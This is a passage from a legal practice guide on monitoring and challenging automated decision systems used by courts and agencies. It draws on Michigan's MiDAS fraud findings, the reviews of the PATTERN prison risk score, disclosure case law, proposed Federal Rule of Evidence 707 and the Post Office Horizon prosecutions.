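
To show that the group's error rate is below about 1 percent, reviewers need 299 error-free cases from that group. If the group receives 5 percent of all decisions, an ordinary random sample would need almost 6,000 decisions to include that many. Drawing a separate sample from the group takes much less work. If the group receives only 100 decisions a year, reviewers can check them all.

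The agency then has to weight the results when it calculates an overall error rate. If a group receives 5 percent of all decisions and 6 percent of those are wrong, while 2 percent are wrong for everyone else, the overall rate is 2.2 percent. Averaging the two groups' rates without weighting them would give 4 percent.

### The UNDP workbook

A small court may have no statistician to run such a plan. UNDP commissioned a simpler yes/no checklist for continuing assessment from DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab, as part of their framework for Indian courts. The checklist is in a workbook called the *Judicial AI Assessment Tool for Courts*. The court first tells the supplier that it will need six documents. The questions below are examples a court could ask about a transcription tool, not the workbook's own wording.

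| Required document | A question it could help answer |
|---|---|
| Baseline measurements from before the tool | Do we know how many mistakes the stenographers made? |
| Success metrics | Has the tool met the target we set for finishing transcripts? |
| Datasheets, which describe the training data | Did the data include the dialects our witnesses speak? |
| Model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limits | Are we using the tool only for those uses? |
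| Performance benchmarks | Has the current version passed the same test as the first? |
| Performance logs | Can we find the errors from a particular week? |

The court agrees on a review schedule with its technical staff and the supplier. Where possible, technically skilled staff who report to the High Court's computer committee complete the checklist. Each result is either "Proceed" or "Action Required". If the supplier has to act, the court must obtain a suitable response "in due time". If the court has to act, it must pause the tool until it has fixed the problem.

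This pause rule depends on who has to fix a problem, not on how much harm it does. A court has to stop using the tool if its own training records are incomplete, but only has to seek a timely response if a supplier's update starts dropping the word "not" from testimony. A court should add its own rule to pause the tool whenever a fault could change the outcome of a case.

As in the technical assessment, a "yes" may show only that someone ran a test, so the court should attach a number to each important question. The workbook is more helpful on changes that lawyers may overlook. For example, a tool that retrains itself on users' corrections can change every day without a new version number. Under the workbook, courts have to plan when to approve automatic retraining.

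### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Grant Bauserman received unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency said he had been ineligible and had intentionally misled it, and demanded $19,910 including penalties and interest. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 while his protest was still unresolved. That September it accepted that he had been eligible and had hidden nothing. It declared its findings "null and void" and later returned his money.

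The agency had warning signs long before it corrected his case. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. In cases that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency only 21 percent of the time. An attorney described travelling to in-person fraud hearings, for which people had taken time off work, and seeing the cases dismissed. A dismissal may not count as a successful appeal, depending on how an agency keeps its statistics.

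In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The audit it covered found that the agency also needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them of fraud. Without knowing what they are accused of, people can hardly prove their innocence.

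The scale of the error became clearer in 2017, when the agency was reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases decided between 2013 and 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, by its own count, the agency had reversed about 47.5 percent of the cases reviewed so far that year. The error rate often quoted for MiDAS, 93 percent, is nearly twice as high, so anyone repeating it would need to check which cases it covers.

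A handful of cases is often enough to show that a system is terrible, even though it takes hundreds to show that one is good. The agency could have discovered an error rate this high with a small sample. If 47.5 percent of fraud findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain at least three errors more than 99.9 percent of the time. One person could have checked 20 files in the first month.

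The agency finished its review in August 2017 and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The refunds came more than two years after the appeals backlog peaked. In December 2023, the agency was still planning to replace technology from the governorship of Rick Snyder, who was in office when MiDAS began, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

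Bauserman, Broe and another recipient, Karl Williams, sued on behalf of everyone in their position. They alleged that the agency had violated the due process clause of Michigan's constitution by taking their property without proper notice or a chance to be heard. The agency argued that the plaintiffs had to use the procedures in the unemployment statute. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that they could claim money damages from the state. It held that such claims are available unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists, and that neither exception applied. Two of the three dissenting judges argued that only the legislature could create such a claim.

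The ruling let the case continue but did not find that the agency had broken the law or owed anyone money. Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022) reports that the lawsuit was seven years old by then and could cover as many as 40,000 people. The decision rests on Michigan's constitution, so lawyers elsewhere can use its reasoning but can't assume their own courts will allow damages.

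### PATTERN's annual review

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Attorney General to annually review, validate and publish the risk assessment system used in federal prisons. The review must compare reoffending rates among similarly classified prisoners to identify any unwarranted differences between demographic groups.

The score, called PATTERN, estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend within three years of release. It has one scale for violent offences and another for general reoffending, which means any return to federal prison or new arrest, apart from most traffic offences. Eligible prisoners normally earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days they participate in approved programmes. Those who stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments can earn 15 days.

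In August 2020 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired two outside consultants to conduct the first review. Its *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes two kinds of error. The first kind was misprints in three scoring scales and a cut-off. On the scale for violent reoffending by women, for example, criminal history was worth up to 20 points instead of 10.

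The other errors affected how the developers had calculated the weights. They had used prisoners' ages at release, whereas prison staff used ages at assessment. They had also counted joining a programme as completing it, and each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed programme. Staff therefore scored people using definitions that differed from those used to calculate the weights.

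PATTERN's errors were not apparent from its reported accuracy. Its four scales had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79, which are high for a risk score. The consultants found the errors by examining the data and the code, so an annual review that only recalculated the AUC could have missed them.

When the consultants corrected the definitions and recalculated the weights, about 11 percent of 130,669 prisoners moved to a different risk category. The line between low and medium risk matters most, because it affects how many days of credit people can earn. Under the provisional new version, 2,893 people moved from medium to low risk, and 2,585 moved from low to medium or high.

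The department first announced that the Bureau of Prisons would reassess 14,170 people, then reduced the number to 1,745. These were the people whose category had changed because of the misprints, and the bureau was to finish reassessing them by 28 February 2021. Everyone else had to wait for new weights, because the Attorney General had not approved the provisional version. The department formally adopted the corrected version, PATTERN 1.3, in April 2022.

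For more than a year, staff used weights that the department knew came from wrongly defined data. The department had some reason to wait, since it had built the first version in a hurry and a rushed correction could have introduced new errors. The institute also argued that the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, because the pandemic had disrupted prison programmes. But this argument doesn't cover the bureau's decisions about who could serve their sentence at home during the pandemic, which also used the score as one factor.

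Later reviews found that people of different races with the same score had different risks of reoffending, a problem that better data entry could not fix. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) found that black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score, and black women 7.9 points less likely than white women. Both gaps had grown since the previous review. The general score underestimated the risk of Native American men by 12.5 points, and the violence score underestimated black men's risk of violence by about 5 points. The department had already moved the cut-offs, which reduced the racial effect, and was exploring whether to predict new convictions instead of arrests.

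The same review shows why error rates for small groups can mislead. It reports that the violence score missed 100 percent of the Asian women who went on to commit a violent offence. The data included only 96 Asian women, and other figures in the table imply that just one of them committed such an offence. The institute marks results that rest on fewer than 30 people in any part of the calculation, a good practice for other agencies to copy.

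The reviews are slow because they wait three years for outcomes. The 2024 review covered people released up to September 2019, before PATTERN came into use, so after four reviews the institute had not yet tested the score on anyone whom staff had scored before release. It also reports results after one and two years, and an agency that needs earlier warning can use those, along with checks of the data going into the score.

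Monitoring should also cover the input data. *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found inaccurate records of who had taken part in prison programmes. Completing programmes lowers a prisoner's score, so these errors could affect the rating, although the auditors did not measure whether they had. GAO also found that staff had completed only about 75 percent of initial risk assessments within the bureau's 28-day limit. Some staff reported that the system had recorded nothing when they pressed the button for a reassessment.

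Reviews of PATTERN have fallen behind their statutory timetable. The first four appeared in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, and in January 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page still listed no later one. The First Step Act requires the Attorney General to reduce any disparities as far as possible, but it does not specify a review result that would suspend use of the score.

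### What to do after stopping a system

The agency's lawyer should secure the records before the engineers repair anything, because a repair can overwrite the evidence. She needs a working copy of the faulty version of the system, its settings, its inputs and outputs, the change history and staff messages about the problem. Automatic deletion must also stop. If the supplier holds the records, she should send it a written demand the same day, relying on the audit rights in the contract.

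Next, the agency should stop acting on doubtful decisions, which includes pausing wage deductions and tax seizures. Turning off the software does not do this by itself, since payroll departments may go on deducting money under orders the software issued months ago. In a criminal court, people still in custody should have their cases reviewed first.

The agency then has to find everyone affected. It can do this quickly if its logs link each decision to a software version and an official, as DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab recommend. Without that link, it may have to review every decision since the system started. The agency should write to each person to explain what went wrong, which decision it affected, what the agency will do and where to get independent advice. If the agency has just learned that people didn't receive its letters, it should also try telephone calls, employers' records and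 local advice groups.

The agency should recalculate debts from its own records where it can, without waiting for people to ask. It should invite people to apply only when it needs information from them, such as the costs they incurred because of the debt. Reopening decisions only on request saves work and respects the wishes of those who would rather forget the matter, but it repeats the problem with appeals, because the people who missed the first letter will probably miss the second.

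The lawyer must also check whether the agency has the power to reopen old decisions and whether time limits prevent it. Michigan's highest court ruled in 2019 that the time to sue ran from the date the agency first took a person's property. The plaintiffs Bauserman and Broe had filed in time, but Williams had not. An agency that admits a system-wide fault should consider waiving its time limits where the law allows. Lawyers for the people affected should not rely on a promised review to extend those deadlines.

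Correcting an error can leave some people worse off. The prison bureau promised that PATTERN's coding errors would not harm any prisoner, so a lawyer could object if the bureau took away credits because of the correction. An agency that finds it has underpaid some people and overpaid others can pay the first group what they are owed and let the second keep the extra money, unless a statute requires the agency to recover it. The people who were overpaid had no way to know that the calculation was wrong, and many will have spent the money.

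A court has less freedom than an agency because its administrators can't rewrite a judge's order. They can give the parties the corrected score and either list the case for a new hearing or tell counsel how to apply for one. The judge then has to consider whether the error mattered. A provisional view she recorded before seeing the score will help. If she didn't record one, a different judge should ideally hear the application.

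The system should return to use only after it passes the original validation test and a new test on the cases that exposed the fault. Someone other than its builders should approve the restart.

### When monitoring the system means monitoring judges

A court can't interpret overrides without knowing who made them. If overrides become rare in one courtroom, the judge may have stopped reading files, or she may be hearing easier cases. But the same data let an administrator rank judges by how often they disagree with the software. A judge who expects the ranking to affect her promotion has a reason to follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong. Overrides would then fall even if the system got worse, so the court would lose a useful warning sign. Its judges would also lose some of their independence.

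Such rankings are also unreliable. Suppose a judge releases 40 defendants against a bail score's advice in a year, and all come back to court. As with the 40 minority-language cases, this rules out only a rate of missed hearings above about 7 percent. A colleague with two missed hearings among 40 may be no worse at judging risk, and may have heard harder cases.

Since 2019, French law has prohibited people from reusing the identities of judges in published decisions to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide. The ban protects judges from being profiled, but it has drawn criticism because it prevents researchers and lawyers from studying whether a judge treats similar people differently. It was written for published judgments and does not solve the problem of a court's internal logs.

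A court could replace judges' names with codes in its monitoring data and give the key to someone with no role in promotion or discipline. Each judge could see her own results in private, with the court's average for comparison, while the monitoring committee saw only combined figures. Codes alone won't protect judges in a court with only three of them, because people can identify each judge from the sitting schedule, so small courts should pool their data. The court should also adopt a written rule against using override rates to decide promotions, pay or case assignments, and keep a record of everyone who looks up an individual judge's results.

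Complete secrecy would go too far. If a judge overrides the score to release white defendants but almost never does so for black defendants with similar records, the people before her have a strong interest in someone finding out. Published criteria should allow the person holding the key to refer such a pattern to the body that handles judicial complaints. That body should read the case files and hear the judge's explanation before it draws any conclusion.

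## Challenging a system for a client and disclosing its known defects

A lawyer contesting a decision for a client needs the figures the agency collects to monitor its system, but she will rarely see them unless she asks. She may not even know that software was involved.

### Finding out that a system was used

Decision letters often don't mention software. A lawyer might suspect that an agency used it if a client's benefit changes when his circumstances haven't, or if several clients receive the same paragraph of reasons. Neither is proof, so she should ask the agency in writing whether it used software.

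A lawyer should ask whether any software, spreadsheet or scoring form calculated, scored, ranked, flagged or summarised anything about her client, and at what stage. If she asks whether "AI" was used, an official can honestly say no about a benefit calculator or a points checklist.

If the agency doesn't answer, she can make a freedom of information request for the supplier's contract and the staff manual. Some governments publish registers or impact assessments. In the EU and the UK, her client can request his personal data, and the agency normally has a month to reply. Appeal deadlines keep running while she waits, so she should file the appeal now and ask to add grounds later.

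### What to ask for

A request for "all documents about the algorithm" is easy to refuse as too broad. The one below names five items.

| Request | What it can prove | Whether an expert is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The software version, settings and cut-off in use on the date of the decision | The agency tested a different version, or changed a rule before the decision | Not to compare dates, but probably to work out what a change did |
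| Every fact used about the client, where it came from, and any value the system assumed | A fact was wrong, or an estimate replaced a missing record | Rarely |
| The full validation report, with counts of people and not just percentages | Nobody tested the system on people like the client, or many of its flags are wrong | Only if the figures themselves are in dispute |
| The log of known faults that could affect this kind of output, including the supplier's own list | The agency knew of a fault when it claimed the system was reliable | Usually, to link a fault to the client's case |
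| The number of overrides, the reasons for them and the time staff had for each case | Human review was a formality | Only to compare groups or small numbers |

The best place for counsel to start is the inputs, because showing that one is wrong can win the case without any argument about statistics. A fault log is harder to use, because an entry shows that a fault existed but not that it changed the client's result. To show that, an expert may have to rerun the calculation with the client's data. If the agency can't reproduce its own result, counsel can argue that it hasn't proved its case.

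Logs also need context. *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) describes two cases in which Bulgarian courts dealt with this. In a dispute over a phishing fraud, a Sofia court used a bank's log files to reconstruct the order of events, including the activation of the bank's app on an unknown device, and a court-appointed expert explained how the transactions worked. In an election dispute, the Constitutional Court did not accept fragments of voting machines' memory without the accompanying official records. A lawyer who asks for a log should therefore ask who produced it, what period it covers and whether anything has been deleted.

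Suppliers often resist disclosure. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that many of the most capable forensic tools are proprietary and that their makers are reluctant to reveal how they work. Counsel can propose a protective order, which limits who may see the material, and request the material in stages, starting with documents, then a working copy for testing, and then the source code only if the first two leave questions unanswered.

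She should also ask her own expert how he uses AI. In a US federal case against Shell, a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to hand over its expert's AI prompts, though the order is on hold while the district judge reviews it. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) also describes a Texas case in which an engineer retained by the manufacturer 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, including the prompt "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury found 3M 30 percent at fault in a $61.5 million verdict.

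### Four successful challenges

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged a score that the district used in deciding whom to dismiss. Software from the company SAS calculated each teacher's score from their students' progress on tests. SAS kept the method secret, and the teachers' expert testified, without contradiction, that nobody could verify a score without the equations, source code and assumptions. The district admitted that mistakes could occur and said that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

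The federal court held that a jury could find a breach of procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something a person is entitled to. It rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including the argument that the score was too irrational to use. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, reasoning that if a secret method is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop the policy. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while they remained unverifiable, and paid $237,000 in legal fees. Because the case never went to trial, the decision is persuasive authority at most.

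*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned the formula Idaho used to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Some budgets fell sharply, and the notices did not explain why. The state at first called the formula a trade secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that blocked the cuts until the state sent proper notices. A year later the trial court held that the budget system violated due process, because the state had discarded most of its records as unreliable when it built the formula and people had no effective way to challenge the result. The court ordered the state to fix the formula, test it regularly, explain its results and help participants who couldn't manage an appeal alone. Under a later settlement, the state agreed to develop a new system.

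The plaintiffs in Idaho could argue that the formula was inaccurate because they had obtained the data behind it. The teachers in Houston had to argue instead that they had been unable to check the accuracy of the system they were challenging. A lawyer should plead both inaccuracy and the inability to check for it, since she won't know at the start which documents she will get.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors relied on TrueAllele in their murder case against Corey Pickett. The program estimates how likely it is that a mixed DNA sample includes a particular person's DNA, so the dispute concerned evidence rather than an automated decision. The developer offered to let the defence inspect the source code only under strict conditions, and estimated that reading its 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. The appeal court ordered disclosure of the code, test records,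 bug reports and change logs under a protective order. It did not exclude the DNA evidence, but ordered disclosure so that the defence could contest the program's reliability at a hearing before trial.

A defendant in New Jersey must show a particular need for the code. The court weighs the reasons for the request, including any expert support. It also considers how specific the request is and whether a protective order can safeguard the developer's property. Courts in other states have required less disclosure. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction that rested on the same program, although the defence had not seen the code. In *Loomis*, described earlier, the court found it enough that the defendant could check the inputs.

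In the European Union, a person can ask for an explanation without first suing over the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed without one late payment on her record.

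If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling answered questions from a court in Vienna, so it did not award the woman a contract or compensation. The right applies only if the decision was automated, and an agency may reply that an official made it. An earlier judgment, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), helps counter that reply because it treats a credit score as an automated decision in its own right if the lender draws strongly on it. British courts may take both rulings into account but don't have to follow them.

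### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Rule 702 already requires expert witnesses in American federal courts to show that their methods are reliable, including any AI they rely on. The difficulty arises when someone other than an expert witness presents AI output. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the expert standard to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to meet that standard.

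The rule was not close to adoption in late 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft these rules, counted 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. In May the committee revised the text but decided not to publish it for further comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that any version was more than three years from taking effect. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October, invited panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

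Supporters say the problem already exists. A federal defender told the committee that her colleagues were seeing such evidence in their cases. She worried less about a plain copy of a phone's contents than about AI that searches the copy for patterns and infers who knows whom, which is an expert's work. The Department of Justice considers the problem hypothetical and thinks judges can handle it with their existing powers.

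Commentators also disagree about whether the rule would keep bad evidence out. *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues that it would let in more unreliable testimony. Other critics fear that parties would offer a machine's conclusions instead of a human expert whom the other side could question. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, replies that "the status quo already allows this". Her argument is more convincing, because adding a reliability test can hardly make such evidence easier to admit than having no test.

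The objection to the rule's scope is stronger. WLF (2026) points out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports concerns that the rule could cover routine location data and surveillance footage, and that expert costs would favour wealthy litigants.

The committee's revised draft addresses some of these points. It covers only "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests. Under a draft note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether the output can be reproduced, and whether independent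 evaluators can get access. Counsel can already raise all these questions in court, even if the rule is never adopted.

Rule 707 would be used mainly at trials, so it would do little for most of the people discussed so far. Apart from the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to bail or sentencing hearings, and benefit agencies generally have their own, looser rules. The narrower definition also covers only systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. It would probably exclude ordinary accounting software, the kind that caused one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice.

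### What the Post Office's lawyers knew

Horizon was Fujitsu accounting software that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. It recorded transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. It did not decide cases or recommend whom to prosecute. When the figures showed a shortfall, Post Office investigators and lawyers chose whether to bring charges and used Horizon's figures as evidence. More than 900 people were convicted in cases involving that evidence. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions, using the right of private bodies in England and Wales to prosecute crimes.

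A private prosecutor has the same duty as a public one to disclose material that might reasonably undermine its case or help the defence. The Post Office failed in this duty when it prosecuted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. She denied stealing the missing £74,000, and her lawyers asked repeatedly for information about faults in Horizon. On Friday 8 October 2010, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received a report by Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, on a fault that could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when they did not. Misra's trial began the following Monday with Jenkins as the prosecution's expert witness, but nobody gave her lawyers the report. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

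Jarnail Singh, a Post Office lawyer who worked on the case, later wrote to colleagues that he hoped it would deter other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". At the public inquiry, he denied that he had known about the fault at the time. Jenkins told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him.

The report was relevant even though the fault was in a new version of Horizon that Misra's branch had not used in the period covered by the charges. Once a party claims that a system is reliable, faults outside the particular transaction become relevant too, and the prosecution was relying on Horizon's general reliability and on an expert who had just documented a serious fault in it.

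In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, advised that Jenkins had failed to disclose faults he knew about and was no longer credible as an expert, and that the Post Office had breached its duties as a prosecutor. Weeks later, after hearing that someone had ordered the minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults shredded, Clarke advised that the Post Office must keep records of those meetings. The firm reviewed only prosecutions since 2010, so people convicted earlier learned nothing from the review. The appellants' lawyers did not receive Clarke's first advice until November 2020.

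By then, a group of branch managers had sued. In *Bates v. Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office had at first questioned whether the log existed, then said it was irrelevant and outside the Post Office's control. In *Hamilton v. Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall reported by an unreliable system as a proven loss and left defendants to show that no loss had occurred. People pursued under Robodebt were in much the same position.

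### The presumption that computers work

English law helped the Post Office do this. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to prove that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

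The presumption is sensible for many machines, since requiring an engineer to testify about every text message would be impractical and a faulty computer sometimes fails obviously. But Horizon could produce wrong figures that looked plausible. A branch manager could rebut the presumption only with evidence of a fault, and most of that evidence was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. Misra's expert could suggest possible faults but could not show that any had occurred.

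A prosecutor must disclose a known fault whether or not the law presumes the computer reliable, so the presumption doesn't excuse the failures of disclosure. Abolishing the presumption would not have helped Misra much if the Post Office had still called the same expert to say that Horizon worked. A proposal by the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists addresses both the presumption and disclosure. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose its error logs, audits and change records. If these revealed a serious problem, that party would have to prove that the problem had not affected the evidence.

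The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested leaving everyday material such as text messages and breathalyser readings out of any new rule, which raises the same problem of definition as Rule 707. Separate reforms, described in the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, would let police use AI to sort and summarise the material in an investigation. Faster searching might help to find a fault report in that material, but only if investigators had obtained the report. Until legislation changes the presumption, defence lawyers should ask for the error log early and explain to the judge why they can't produce evidence of a fault without it.

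### The inquiry and the regulators

Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by legislation in 2024. The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, questioned many of the lawyers in public and obtained documents that would normally have stayed privileged. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covers the harm people suffered and their compensation rather than the lawyers' conduct. The government tracks its response to the inquiry's recommendations on a public dashboard, last updated on 13 October 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*, 2026).

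Professional discipline has been slow. The Solicitors Regulation Authority reports more than 20 live investigations into solicitors and law firms, on matters including the supervision of prosecutions, duties relating to expert witnesses, failures of disclosure and the improper use of privilege. In June 2026 it announced its first two referrals to the disciplinary tribunal, but neither is about concealing faults in Horizon. Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's general counsel from 2015 to 2019, faces an allegation that she did not cooperate fully with the inquiry. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that she lives in Australia and that the inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, had no adequate way to compel her to give evidence. The other solicitor faces allegations about fees, correspondence and confidentiality involving two clients, according to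 Legal Cheek's *SRA charges first solicitors tied to Post Office scandal* (2026). The tribunal has yet to decide either case.

The regulators may also lack the powers they need. Rose (2026), in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*, reports that the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, cannot compel anyone to produce evidence. The solicitors' regulator can, but in September 2026 the High Court ruled in an unrelated case that this power does not cover legally privileged material. The solicitors' regulator has permission to seek an appeal directly to the Supreme Court. The ruling matters because the Post Office waived privilege only in part, for the inquiry, and much of the evidence about what lawyers knew is in their advice.

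### Advising a client whose system has a known fault

Suppose a benefits agency is defending appeals against its debt calculations, and its lawyer learns that the software sometimes counts a returned rent deposit as income. Under the duties of candour described earlier, she cannot tell a tribunal that the system is reliable. She also has to decide what to disclose, and to whom.

The lawyer should ask the engineers and the supplier in writing about every known fault before she makes any claim about the system, and ask again before each hearing. The fault log may contain thousands of trivial entries, and disclosing them all without explanation could hide the important one. She can disclose an index, point out the faults that could affect a debt, and let the other side's expert choose which entries to read in full. Copying a lawyer into an email about a fault doesn't make the fault privileged.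 Facts about the error generally have to be disclosed even if her advice about the rent deposits may stay confidential.

The engineer who built the software can explain how it works, but is a poor choice as the independent expert who assesses its performance. That expert needs to be told in writing that an expert's duty is to the court and includes disclosing facts that hurt the agency's case.

Disclosure is hardest in closed cases. Even after a trial, English prosecutors must disclose material that casts doubt on the conviction. The duty is less clear when an agency has won a civil or benefits case, and managers may argue that reopening old decisions will cost more than the debts are worth. The lawyer should still advise the agency to trace everyone affected, as it would after stopping a system, and to search back to the date the fault began. The Post Office's 2013 review made the mistake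 of going back only to the introduction of the software version then in use.
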